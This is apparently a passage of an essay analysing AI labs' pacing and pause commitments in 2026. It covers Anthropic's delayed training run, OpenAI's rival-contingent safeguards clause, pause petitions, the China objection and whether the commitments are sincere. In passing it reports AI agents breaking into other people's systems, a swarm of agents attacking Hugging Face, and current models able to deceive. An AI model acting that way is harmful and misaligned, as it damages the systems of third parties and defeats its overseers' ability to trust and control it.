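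All these delays fall short of Amodei's own goal. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if Anthropic stopped all capability research for 14 days each time, the pauses would total only twelve weeks.

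But the November delay can be useful even if it hardly slows progress. Its stated purpose is to have better security and alignment in place before the next model exists. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the weights, it prevents a serious harm without postponing any capability. The estimate of two to three days is a good reason not to count the delay as slowing the race, but it doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be.

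### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies have also left themselves the option of doing less on safety if their competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

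The reasoning behind such a clause is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters do little to stop them, while honest customers still face refusals. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds another source of danger. If each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of the two does so is almost 10 per cent.

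A clause like this could discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since any advantage would disappear once OpenAI did the same. It could also let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead of invoking the clause. It also said it would revise the framework because it needed an approach that went further.

Anthropic's promises became more conditional too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pausing training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone, and the company argued that if careful developers stopped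 while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That argument depends on what happens when a careful lab leaves the race. A defence of Anthropic in the same LessWrong discussion supposes, for illustration, that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and only 60 per cent if someone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would seem to make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

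However, Anthropic can't be sure of finishing first. If it has an even chance of doing so, the average chance of a good result is 70 per cent if it stays in the race and 60 per cent if it leaves. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance by ten percentage points whoever wins, staying has no advantage. Zarkesh and Amodei disagree about this effect, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

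Anthropic delayed a training run on its own nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The delay is consistent with its new policy, which still allows for one when the company is ahead, and with the Armstrong model, in which a leader can use its lead for safety. But a lab that pauses only when it is ahead gives little protection if a less careful rival leads. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That promise applies regardless of what rivals do, though only Anthropic decides whether its condition has been met.

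### Calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that month, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. He wanted the US government to be able to block dangerous releases but thought it was too early for more aggressive measures.

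*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. The petition asks for the tools to slow down, but doesn't ask any company to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to develop at least as fast as the petition's opponents want it to. They are trying to prevent a far greater acceleration once AI can do its own research. He quotes Daniel Eth, who takes "pause" to mean stepping on the brakes and "pace" to mean not attaching a rocket engine to the car. This distinction helps to explain how two competing companies could sign so quickly, since they can agree to prevent that later acceleration while disagreeing about how fast to develop AI today.

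By September, Amodei wanted the labs to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

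Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous AI. He compared studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria. Current models can do both, so he thinks researchers would now make good use of extra time. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an agreement that includes authoritarian governments.

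The second essay proposes a law based on the plan. Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release, so the law would cover models that a lab keeps private.

OpenAI's leaders have said similar things. Altman said on a podcast that labs may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, and 北京商报 reports that he publicly supported Amodei's call. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes this as part of a wider debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast to go.

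Hassabis has focused on common standards, including the body he proposed in July. He said at Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country took part. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and that July he launched xAI. Nolan lists Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI, among the companies whose employees signed the 2026 petition.

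### What about China?

The main objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies will overtake American ones. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Later that month Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said America was leading China by a lot.

If Trump is right about the lead, though, America can use some of it on safety and still stay ahead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use 12 to 23 per cent of that, even if it held back all American progress for the full six weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would lead to a 126-day delay, which would use 35 to 69 per cent. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use all of it.

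Amodei replies that America can also lengthen its lead, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this leaves room for reasonable precautions. Some precautions also help America compete with China. If Chinese spies steal an American lab's model weights, the lab loses its lead at once, so a delay to protect the weights could preserve more of the lead than it uses. Because Chinese labs distil American models, a slower American frontier would probably slow them a little too.

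These replies justify delays of weeks or a few months. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, longer than America's lead allows. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

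A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's call for a pause also concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting incidents. The agreement doesn't limit development, but it weakens the claim that China won't cooperate on AI safety at all. It is still unknown whether China would accept a limit. An American pause could persuade China to negotiate, or it could just give China time to catch up.

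### Are the calls self-serving?

Some critics doubt that the labs mean what they say. The Fudan analysis argues that Anthropic's proposal is part of a long campaign to strengthen its market position by building a reputation for safety. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, said technology companies have often taken one position in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

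Bores's example is strong evidence because an audit law would bind OpenAI's rivals too, and a company that holds back on safety only because it fears falling behind should welcome such a rule. OpenAI could reasonably object to a badly written bill, but it would then need to support a better one. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which governments don't yet require.

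In his proposal for a federal law, Amodei rejects giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for following the rules, and he thinks states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. Both positions would cost Anthropic money if Congress agreed. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably ask for immunity. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that smaller competitors find hard to afford, so the proposal may serve both safety and the company's interests.

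### What does a costly act reveal?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic would give up an advantage for safety. If sincere and insincere labs would both sign a petition, the rival's estimate should still be 50 per cent after Anthropic signs it.

A lab can make a rival more confident that it is sincere about safety by making a sacrifice that an insincere lab probably wouldn't make. Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the lab is sincere. If a sincere lab would have a 60 per cent chance of delaying a training run and an insincere one only 15 per cent, seeing a delay should raise the rival's estimate to 80 per cent. But if the delay sacrifices little, or looks good to investors, an insincere lab might have a 45 per cent chance of delaying too. The rival's estimate should then rise only to 57 per cent.

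The pauses after accidents are fairly weak evidence by this standard. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems has selfish reasons to stop them, including lawsuits and angry governments. OpenAI's decisions to abandon a training run and keep its largest one on hold are stronger evidence, because a less cautious company might have fixed the network filters and carried on.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, since no accident forced it. How much the delay hurt the company is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. This suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, although other news could have caused the rise. Looking at the company's longer record, Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't,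 and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

Anthropic tries to make safety a competitive advantage. Amodei says that when recruits join because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is a good way to spread safety measures, but a measure that helps a lab recruit is weaker evidence that the lab gave something up for safety. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

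Anthropic's motives matter less to a rival deciding whether to slow down than what Anthropic will do next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A lab could provide this by announcing in advance what would make it pause and letting outsiders confirm that it had paused. Even then, a lab that accepts a six-week delay while it is ahead might refuse a six-month one, or any delay once it is behind. Anthropic may face that choice in January if its safety work isn't finished and a competitor has released a better model.
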